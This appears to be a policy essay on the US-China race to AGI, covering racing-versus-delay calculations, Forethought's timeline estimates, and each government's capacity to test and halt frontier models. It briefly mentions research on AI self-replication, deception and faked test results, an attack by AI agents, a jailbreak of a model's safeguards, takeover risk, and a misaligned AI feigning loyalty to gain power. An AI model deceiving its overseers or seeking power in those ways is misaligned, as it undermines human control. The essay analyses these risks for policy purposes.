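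Companies have been slower. Several Chinese developers signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was patchy too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, but most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is preparing training data. Some people told the Asia Society that American chip controls leave Chinese companies with too little compute for testing. That may be true, but the companies still choose how to divide the chips they have between testing and training.

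Research on the safety of the most advanced AI is also newer in China. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* puts the gap with the West at multiples rather than orders of magnitude, and describes Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and faked test results that closely match Western ones. The gap in research may matter less than the gap in practice, because Western researchers publish much of their alignment work and a Chinese company could use it if it wanted to and had the time.

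A shortage of time might be the bigger problem. Since the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with several American companies close behind. The leading Chinese developer would have little time to be cautious, whatever its intentions. The Chinese government might reduce competition within China by merging the country's developers into one project, but it couldn't reduce competition from abroad.

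Overall, the top three American developers are probably more careful than any Chinese developer. But the difference between those three and xAI looks at least as large as the difference between the countries, and nobody has shown that any company's care would be enough to keep control of a superintelligence.

### If a Chinese winner kept control

If alignment works, the main reason to fear a Chinese victory is that a one-party state could last forever once it no longer needed its people's cooperation, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue. Commenters in the 2025 forum discussion cited the scale of the police state in Xinjiang and the crackdown in Hong Kong as evidence of how the Communist Party treats people it has no need to please.

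They also argued that because the Chinese Communist Party controls the media, the world would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early accidents at a Chinese AGI project, just as it has struggled to learn how Covid-19 began. Another commenter replied that top AI developers publish little in any country. American employees can take their complaints to reporters and members of Congress, though, and some have.

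The other advantage was the ability to change course. American voters will replace their government several times in the next two decades, and perhaps once or twice before AGI arrives. Courts, newspapers and non-profits can also obstruct a president. This matters even to someone with a low opinion of American leaders, because those leaders can be removed. Over a longer period, the ability to change course also lets a society correct its moral mistakes. One commenter's example was that slaves built the White House and a descendant of slaves later lived there as First Lady.

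An all-powerful Communist Party might be milder than today's. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear protests or free speech, and with superhuman advice it could make its people rich while giving up little itself. But authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control once they felt secure. People in such a state would also have only the freedoms their rulers were willing to give them.

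### If an American winner kept control

The person who started the forum discussion, like nearly four in five people in the world, was neither American nor Chinese, and asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's AGI. An AI that served the American national interest might do very little for non-citizens. One American commenter answered that "America First" is at least controversial among American intellectuals, while people he had talked to in China were puzzled that a country would follow any other policy. His impression rests on only a few conversations, and a candidate who ran on "America First" has won two presidential elections.

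Another commenter expected China to share the wealth from AGI more fairly, since American wages had stagnated while the rich grew much richer. But Xi Jinping has spoken against what he calls "welfarism", and his government has preferred funding strategic industries to giving households money. Either country's current policies may be a poor guide to how it would share vastly more wealth.

The more serious doubt is who in the United States would be in control. A person or a small group would have to give the AI its instructions, though people who want America to win often talk as if "democracy" would hold the power. That could be the president and a few officials if the government took over the leading companies as they approached superintelligence, or a chief executive if it didn't. The companies would be a weak check on either if their own staff can't restrain the people in charge. The Future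 of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers.

The usual checks on a president, possibly including elections, may not survive superintelligence. According to one theory, elites in Western countries gave ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes and revolutions. If superintelligence removed those threats, American elections would depend on whether powerful people were willing to keep holding them.

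If one person ended up with control, that person's character would probably matter more than which country they led. Leaders differ enormously within each country, and neither system is good at keeping ruthless people out of high office. The country matters most if American institutions last long enough to decide how the AI is used. They have a fair chance of doing so, and anything similar is much less likely in China, so an American-led outcome still looks better on average. But superintelligence would not necessarily preserve the current difference between the two political systems.

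### How much danger is worth accepting to win

A simple calculation shows how these judgements combine. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let w be the chance that the United States wins and p the chance that the winner's AI is misaligned. An American win with aligned AI is worth 1, a Chinese win with aligned AI is worth v, and misaligned AI is worth 0. The expected value is

(1 − p)(w + (1 − w)v).

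Suppose that without a race, the United States has a 70% chance of winning (w = 0.7) and the risk from American AI (p) is 10%. Racing raises w to 0.9 but also raises p. If an American win is worth 1 and a Chinese win 0.5, holding back is worth 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 0.765. Racing is worth (1 − p) × 0.95, which is more than 0.765 only if p is below 19.5%. The table gives the highest risk from American AI at which racing is still the better choice.

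| Value of a Chinese win with aligned AI (v) | Same risk whoever wins | Chinese AI 10 points riskier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| 0.8 | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 12% |

Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should accept the risk tripling from 10% to 30%, but someone who thinks it would be only a fifth worse than an American victory should accept very little extra risk.

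The formula assumes that p is the same whoever wins. The last column instead assumes that Chinese AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be misaligned, with or without a race. Winning then has some value even to a person who doesn't care which country rules, because it keeps the more dangerous developer from getting there first. But a gap of 10 points raises the acceptable risk by at most 2 points. If Chinese AI were the safer of the two, the same person would have no reason to race.

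Doubts about American institutions raise v. Suppose aligned AI is worth half as much under a dictatorship as under an accountable government, and an American victory has an even chance of ending in dictatorship. An American victory is then worth 0.75 on average and a Chinese one 0.5, so v is about 0.67. The acceptable risk falls from 19.5% to 16.2%.

How much risk racing adds also depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. At v = 0.5, racing can add up to 9.5 points of risk if p starts at 10%, but only about 5 if p starts at 50%, because a country that is likely to lose control of its AI gains less by winning.

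The most doubtful assumption may be that w, America's chance of winning, would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. If China responded by racing too, and w rose only to 0.75, the acceptable risk at v = 0.5 would fall from 19.5% to 12.6%.

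## How rivalry changes whether early or late AI is safer

America's chance of winning depends partly on when AGI arrives. A later date would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but it would also give China more time to catch up. Whether delay makes the world safer depends on how quickly alignment research progresses and how quickly China catches up, and on whether both countries wait or only one does.

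### The case for arriving early

In 2023, some people who worried about losing control of AI argued that AGI coming soon might still be better. If the boom in language models had started ten years later, China might have played a much larger role in it. American companies could agree on precautions with one another more easily than with China, so it seemed better to gain experience with powerful systems before China's role grew large.

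They also thought an early start would make the takeoff smoother. Chips get cheaper and methods improve even when nobody is training very large models, so companies that held back for a decade and then spent heavily might jump straight to a far more capable system. Researchers call the unused capacity that builds up in the meantime a hardware overhang, and companies that spend early use it up in smaller steps. Finally, the leading companies in 2023 seemed to take the danger more seriously than those that might overtake them.

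Others answered that the point about China mattered if the alternative was a 30-year delay, but not if it was a ten-year one. They believed American companies were several years ahead of China and much closer to each other, so they worried more about a race between companies. Their estimate of the lead no longer holds, since evaluators now put it at four to eight months. But they were right that the length of the delay matters, because China can gain from delay in a fast way and a slow way.

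China could take the lead quickly if the United States alone stopped developing AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that China would then catch up in about a year. That is longer than the present gap because Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy. If AGI is hard to build and both countries keep working on it, China would pull ahead only if its chips, companies and factories improved faster than America's over many years.

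### Whether time favours China

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue that with more time, China is more likely to make advanced chips at home and its AI companies are more likely to overtake Western ones. If better software alone were enough for an intelligence explosion, the explosion would probably come early, because AI can improve software faster than it can expand chip production. An intelligence explosion in 2045 would be more likely to depend on building chips in huge numbers, and China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly.

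This is plausible for factories. Taylor and MacAskill say much less about why American companies, with the same extra years, would lose their advantage in research.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that the American decision to sell China powerful chips could advance China's computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. If so, this one policy decision could help China as much as a delay of several years. Anthropic thinks better policy could instead widen the American lead by 2028.

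China's gains might also come late. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that China needs about ten years to catch up in chip production. If so, its disadvantage in chips would end around 2035, and its chance of leading might change little for most of a decade before rising sharply. That would fit the view that a 30-year delay is much more dangerous than a ten-year one.

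### What a year of delay is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the benefits and costs of delaying superintelligence by separating step risks from state risks. A step risk comes from a single dangerous event, such as switching on the first superintelligence. State risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Delay lets researchers reduce the step risk from AI, but state risks keep accumulating because there is no aligned superintelligence to prevent them.

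McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003 points of existential risk a year. Other new technologies, especially engineered diseases, might add about 8 points over the century, which is less than 0.1 points a year if spread evenly. On these figures, waiting is safer.

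Extra time could also bring warnings and better rules. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and similar failures might persuade governments too, if they happen while AI is still weak enough to contain. But McAleese notes that war or worse relations could make cooperation harder and encourage recklessness. Ten years of growing hostility might leave the two countries less able to handle AGI, even if their researchers knew more about alignment.

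His main calculation leaves out the possibility that a worse winner gets there first. The previous section's formula can include it. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the United States has a 90% chance of winning, and a Chinese victory with aligned AI is worth half as much as an American one. Going ahead now is worth 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.475. If waiting a year raises the chance of alignment to 51%, it is worthwhile as long as America's chance of winning stays above about 86.3%, a drop of less than 3.7 percentage points. The table gives this limit for other assumptions.

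| Value of a Chinese win with aligned AI | If the risk of misalignment is 50% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points a year | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China to AGI at 95% if AI research is automated by 2027, 80% if by 2035 and 50% if by 2045. America's chance falls by about 1.9 points a year until 2035 and 3 points a year after that. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.5 and AI is very dangerous, waiting is worthwhile in both periods because both rates are below the 3.7-point limit. If the risk is only 10%, waiting is barely worthwhile before 2035 and a mistake afterwards. These limits depend on McAleese's figure of one point a year for safety research, which was a guess. If safety research were twice as productive, the limits would roughly double.

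People who care mainly about those alive today have another reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligence might cure ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would give people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. On this view, very long delays are usually a mistake even if China gains nothing from them.

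### Forethought's three dates

Taylor and MacAskill compare futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To find when preventing an AI takeover would do the most good, they estimate how good the future would be without one. Their measure is roughly the chance of a "near-best" future, a much higher standard than avoiding disaster.

They multiply four probabilities. The first is the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor calculates this probability from the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage.

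| Taylor's assumptions | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The United States gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| A small group then seizes power in the United States | 22% | 10% | 7% |

She assumes that a Chinese advantage has about a 50% chance of leading to extreme concentration, whatever the date. For 2027, the risk through China is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%, and the risk through the United States is 0.85 × 0.22, or 18.7%. The total is 23.7%, which leaves about a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. An American advantage therefore accounts for almost four-fifths of the risk in 2027, but by 2045 a Chinese advantage accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

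Taylor expects the American danger to fall because a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world would make coups harder. She doesn't make the same allowance for China, although its government could change for better or worse in 20 years.

The other three factors are the chance of avoiding catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, the chance that enough people with good values hold power, and the chance that those people avoid settling on their values too early, being misled, or failing to strike good bargains with people who want different things. Each factor assumes success in the ones before it.

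| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

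Forethought printed 0.14 as the product of Taylor's four figures for 2045, but they multiply to 0.157. With that correction, 2035 is about 1.75 times as good as 2045 on her figures, not 1.93 times, and about 1.3 times as good as 2027. Her order from best to worst is still 2035, 2027, 2045. On MacAskill's figures, 2035 is about 1.6 times as good as either 2027 or 2045, which are too close to separate.

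Both authors consider their estimates very imprecise. Taylor calls many of the numbers "illegible guesses", and both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They had expected the latest date to look best, and changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much China's chances might grow.

### How much depends on China

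Taylor's preference for 2035 comes mostly from the last two factors, which together make 2035 about 1.6 times as good as 2045. The first two make it only about 1.08 times as good. The table below therefore shows the effect of changing China's chances in two cases, one with her figures for the last two factors and one with those factors fixed at their 2027 values. Any chance that China loses goes to the United States, and vice versa.

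| China's chance of a decisive advantage in 2027, 2035 and 2045 | Last two factors | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | Taylor's | 0.211 | 0.300 | 0.188 |
| 10%, 30%, 50% | Taylor's | 0.211 | 0.273 | 0.152 |
| 10%, 50%, 70% | Taylor's | 0.211 | 0.245 | 0.134 |
| 10%, 10%, 10% | Fixed | 0.211 | 0.239 | 0.243 |
| 10%, 30%, 50% | Fixed | 0.211 | 0.218 | 0.196 |
| 10%, 50%, 70% | Fixed | 0.211 | 0.196 | 0.173 |

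(Taylor's own assumptions give 0.152 for 2045 instead of 0.157 because they imply a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration, and she lists 75%.)

If Taylor's last two factors are held constant, the best date depends on how fast China gains ground. The latest date is best by a small margin if China never gains, 2035 is best on Taylor's assumptions, and 2027 is best if China gains faster. If the two factors vary, 2035 is best in all three cases, and China's chance of a decisive advantage in 2035 would have to reach about 75% before 2027 looked better.

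The top half of the table understates China's importance, because worries about China already lower the 2045 figures for the last two factors. For example, Taylor thinks an open society is most likely on the middle date, and MacAskill thinks a Chinese victory would leave power with fewer people, even if that were more than 20. But neither author shows how much of the difference comes from China, so the estimate can't establish that 2035 is a uniquely good date. It does give a reason to fear a long delay to someone who expects China to gain ground steadily and thinks a Chinese victory would be very bad.

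### The chance of surviving to see it

All these figures assume that AI doesn't take over, so a full comparison of the dates requires multiplying each figure by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think this chance is higher if AI arrives later, because more people would be working on the problem and they would know more. A slower takeoff would also help developers use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. The main argument for earlier AI is that today's systems gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, while the systems of 2045 might learn in some more alien way.

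Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of takeover were 40% in 2027, 20% in 2035 and 10% in 2045. Taylor's products would become 0.13, 0.22 and 0.14, so 2045 would now rank above 2027 but still well below 2035. On her figures, even if the risk fell to zero by 2045, waiting from 2035 until then would be worthwhile only if the risk in 2035 were above 43%.

That result depends heavily on aiming for a near-best future. A person who only wanted to avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes would use only the first two factors. Taylor's scores would then be 74%, 77% and 71%, which are close enough for the risk of takeover to determine which date this person prefers. If that risk were 20% in 2035, they would prefer 2045 as long as it had fallen below about 14% by then. Many of the people who disagree about delay may therefore agree about China but differ over how good a future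 they are trying to secure.

### Waiting on purpose

Forethought's dates mostly reflect how hard AI progress turns out to be, rather than which policies governments choose. If nobody has automated AI research by 2040, that is probably because progress is hard, which would also make takeoff slow. But if a government delayed until 2045 a technology that companies could have built in 2027, the late date would not bring a slow takeoff. Chips would have piled up in the meantime, and progress might be extremely fast once the restraint ended. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the group warns elsewhere that the idle chips could act as "dry tinder" if such an agreement collapsed.

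The same chips could make a delay more useful if somebody controlled how companies used them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab whose compute doubles every six months. At full speed with no delay, the lab uses half its compute to develop AI. If it starts a year late, it has four times as much compute, so it can follow the same path with an eighth of it and use much of the rest for safety.

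Gan allows 12 months of delay, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. The takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, so the lab has 30 months. To keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger from the final model nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this would take at least 17 months even if the lab used all its compute for safety. A lab that does safety research first and then follows the original path can stay below the ceiling and finish within 30 months, and one version of this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can do both, and the regulator would have to accept more danger or risk letting China take the lead.

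The most useful time to slow down is probably late, when AI is capable enough to help with alignment and rushing is more dangerous. Bostrom also often favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. But a rival a few months behind is most threatening at that late stage. Slowing down earlier would be easier, but might use up the lead before it was most needed. The AI Futures Project thinks the lead could survive an early slowdown if companies used the time to improve security, because Chinese spies would then be less likely to steal the far more capable models that came later.

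### What progress in 2026 changes

Early dates have become much more likely. In a July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. It associates full automation of coding with a speed-up of about 20 times, and assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. At that rate, the speed-up would go from 4 times to 20 times in about 13 months.

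Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, though the rise in their estimates would still be striking unless they had become much more biased. Faster coding doesn't guarantee much faster research. The Institute for Progress finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but says people understand much less about how far automation would speed up AI or what dangers it would bring.

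If AI research is automated by 2028, China will have had little time to build a chip industry that can match America's. People who hoped in 2023 that AGI would arrive before China caught up may partly get what they wanted. But an early date leaves less time for alignment work and, by Taylor's figures, makes an American seizure of power the larger danger.

Rivalry also makes a delay until 2045 less realistic than an extra year or two around 2028. On Taylor's and MacAskill's figures, China's long-term growth would raise its chance of winning by only two or three percentage points a year. A pause by the United States alone could raise that chance by far more, because China might catch up within the first year. The pause would be much safer if China paused too.

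## How the capacity of each country's institutions changes the risk

Extra time before AGI is worth more if a government can use it. Whether it can depends mostly on the country's institutional capacity, meaning the government's ability to see what developers are doing, judge whether it is dangerous, stop it if it is, and correct its own mistakes.

To prevent a disaster, a government must see a dangerous AI system, judge the danger and stop the system. Suppose it has an independent two-in-three chance of managing each step. It then has only about a 30% chance of managing all three, and making one step certain would raise that only to 44%. Any government will misjudge some systems, so the ability to correct mistakes is useful over many decisions.

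### How a trend enters a risk estimate

Let p be the chance that developers would cause a catastrophe if no government stepped in, and q the chance that a government would prevent it. The risk is then p(1 − q). On McAleese's figures, alignment research would lower p from 50% to 40% in ten years. If q is 30% today, the present risk is 35%. The table shows the risk after a ten-year delay.

| Chance that the government prevents the disaster | Risk after ten years |
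|---|---|
| Rises to 50% | 20% |
| Stays at 30% | 28% |
| Falls to 12.5% | 35% |
| Falls to 5% | 38% |

On these numbers, delay would stop helping only if institutions lost more than half their ability to prevent a disaster. If alignment research were half as productive, delay would stop helping once that ability fell from 30% to about 22%.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes how such a decline might happen. In its scenario, AI that poses no threat to humanity's survival first overwhelms slow governments. AI-assisted lawsuits flood the courts, tax revenue falls, and regulators can track only a small part of the economy, so private companies take over much of the state's work. When engineers are ready to switch on a superintelligence in about 2045, nobody is left who could stop them. The scenario is more a warning than a forecast, because it assumes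 that the US government barely changes for two decades while everything around it changes.

If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, slow trends in government capacity will have little time to take effect, so what governments can do now will matter more than whether their capacity is growing or shrinking.

### Who tests the models in Washington

Most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models is in CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Scott Alexander allowed $25 million for the testing that one large company would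 have to do.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI still joined British testers in assessing Kimi K3 that summer, but by November it had stopped publishing.

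In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. Officials who work closer to the president may find it easier to get a dangerous model stopped, but outsiders can't catch their mistakes if they publish nothing.

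The US government lost technical staff in 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed many federal workers, including AI specialists. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was supposed to modernise the government, was responsible for much of the loss. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* concludes that DOGE depleted agencies' technical capacity and made a cautious bureaucracy even less willing to experiment.

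The US government does have some direct experience with advanced AI models, though. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with the national laboratories to test, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. These agencies know a great deal about weapons and hacking, but that is only part of what they would need to tell whether a system was hiding its goals.

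Congress could make the center harder to neglect by writing it into law and authorizing its funding. A House committee advanced a bill to do this in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The power to stop a model

In May 2026, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make companies submit their models for vetting. Trump's executive order of 2 June claimed no such authority. It invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release, for classified tests of the models' hacking ability, and ruled out mandatory licensing.

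Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on export control law, which it had never used to restrict access to an AI model.

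The episode showed that Washington can stop a release in an afternoon, but whether it judged the danger well is much less clear. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* blames the lack of any trusted process for evaluating such claims. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had granted.

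The ban was temporary, but other companies noticed. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that vetting is now voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 release. The administration finished its rules for these reviews in August and kept them secret, which makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies alike.

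The June order also didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models inside the company. An intelligence explosion would begin with that kind of internal use, perhaps months before a release. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block training and internal use too, but Congress hasn't passed it. For now, the White House relies on September's voluntary safety accord and hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

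The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI review models and that the export control bureau restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can get a model banned. This is a real drawback of combining a strong power to restrict models with voluntary disclosure, and a legal duty to disclose would reduce it.

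### Slow adoption and the fear of collapse

A government that makes little use of AI may not keep up with companies that use it widely. *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob's 2025 report for Forethought, found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the gap was widening. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were even further behind than the totals suggested. Vaintrob blames scarce talent, old computer systems, slow purchasing rules, and incentives that punish officials for failed experiments but hardly reward successful ones.

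These obstacles would matter more as AI progress sped up, since the same delay would then leave agencies further behind in ability.

Vaintrob describes two ways this could end badly. In the first, "state capacity collapse", the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. In the second, it catches up in a panic after a crisis. Agencies hand important work to powerful AI without testing it properly, and buy it from a few companies that can dictate terms. Vaintrob would prepare for a collapse by building substitutes outside the federal government, such as independent auditors, safety agreements made directly with AI companies, and institutions in countries like Britain or the Netherlands. For a panic, Vaintrob would have teams of experts ready to join the government at short notice.

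But a government's adoption of AI is only a rough guide to its ability to govern AI. A small team of good testers could judge a model well even if the rest of the government still used paper forms. Adoption probably matters more in a fast-moving crisis, when officials would have to read thousands of incident reports or check whether many companies were obeying a new rule. Rapid adoption is also risky because other countries might see it as a threat and hurry to match it.

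More recent evidence shows slow improvement. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which uses records from 2023 to 2025, finds that adoption sped up considerably but remained concentrated in a few large agencies.

### What China's regulators can do

China's government has more formal power over its AI developers than the US government has over American ones. According to Caixin Global, Chinese companies file their algorithms with the government, undergo mandatory safety assessments, label AI-generated content under a 2025 national standard, and submit some work for ethical review. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation, which could add to these powers.

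The Chinese government built many of its tools for overseeing AI to control what the public reads. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, but not systems that a developer uses only internally, so a company could satisfy the censors while running a far more capable model in its own offices. American officials have much the same gap in oversight, though Beijing could probably close its gap faster because it can send officials into a company without waiting for a new law.

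Officials who knew what to look for would be harder to find. Asia Society reports that Beijing has no agency with clear responsibility for evaluating the risks of frontier AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the nearest equivalent to CAISI, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several members test models, but the network itself doesn't. Chinese testers also seem to have weaker ties to AI companies than CAISI does, and to lack comparable arrangements for working with experts on cyberattacks and biological weapons or for testing under classified conditions.

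Using the power to stop could also have drawbacks for Beijing. The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control", in which Beijing can compel its AI companies to do almost anything except stay at the frontier. If it took over a leading developer, the best researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time pleasing officials. That gives Beijing a reason to hesitate, but driving away researchers would hardly matter if the aim were to stop a dangerous project.

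### Whether the party would pull the plug

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thinks the Communist Party's wish to keep power would make it willing to stop a dangerous AI. In a 2025 interview, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the party fears someone, at home or abroad, will use AI to undermine it. He cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier he considers most likely to oversee any large AGI effort. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China can't go all out on AI without developing the brakes at the same time.

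Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop an AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already do this, because every major Chinese internet company has a team like that. He also thinks the party would accept slower growth, or even deaths, to avoid losing power. If that's right, a party with bad motives might shut down a rogue AI faster than a democracy worried about its stock market would.

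The usual reply is that officials in such systems hide bad news. A person who reports a problem may look like a troublemaker or be blamed for it, as happened in the Soviet Union before and after the Chernobyl disaster. Shih's own account of Chinese politics supports this objection. He says Xi makes most major decisions in small groups where almost everyone else is junior to him and nobody dares to disagree, and that Xi has purged officials who were slow to act. Xi has also told industry leaders to accelerate technology, so an official who slowed development too early would be taking a risk.

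But the danger of reporting bad news depends on what the news is about. An official who warns that a private company's AI threatens the party may be rewarded, while one who admits that a state project he approved is out of control may go to prison. Shih also says that experts have many ways of reaching the leadership, and that Xi and his colleagues ask visiting lecturers unscripted questions. His argument is therefore fairly strong for China's present system of private developers, but much weaker for the kind of secret state project that a race might produce.

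A more serious weakness is the kind of AI behavior that would prompt the party to act. When Patel asked for an example, Shih described an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned AI clever enough to be a threat would probably appear loyal instead and help the police find dissidents, which would give the party good reason to grant it more power.

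China also lacks some of the ways other countries discover their mistakes. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that a one-party state won't tolerate a truly independent AI regulator, because powerful officials and the businesses they support don't want anyone checking on them. The events at CAISI show that American officials can suppress findings too, but within months Congress and the press were asking why the reports had stopped.

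### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union each have part of what the superpowers lack. Britain's AI Security Institute has the money and staff to test leading models, and it publishes its findings, which its American counterpart has largely stopped doing. But it can't block a model's release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models, fining companies and restricting sales in Europe. These powers work best on companies that are still selling ordinary products, because a company that expected to build superintelligence within months might give up European customers for a while. Neither Britain nor the EU can easily stop a training run in the United States or China.

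### Why neither bureaucracy is ready for talks

An agreement between the United States and China would also be harder to reach because the people who understand the models are separate from those who can act on them. Asia Society calls this division the "expertise-authority gap". Its analysts accept that mistrust is a fundamental obstacle, but argue that even if both leaders wanted to cooperate, they would lack the officials to do it.

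In the United States, CAISI can evaluate a model but can't regulate one. The intelligence agencies have influence and secrets but are awkward partners for talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the trade negotiations that produced the plan for talks, but his staff is small and his department doesn't usually deal with AI. In China, the foreign ministry speaks for the country abroad but has neither the technical knowledge nor the rank to direct the internet regulator, the planning agency, the police or the army.

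In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, but diplomats and White House staff led the talks rather than people who tested models. The talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society concludes that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel, not a process" unless agencies support it.

Finding counterparts is also awkward, because CAISI is a government office and its Chinese equivalent is a loose network. One of that network's strongest members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is under American trade restrictions. The two sides could also misunderstand each other's requests. Chinese researchers say they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can hear as a demand for American technology.

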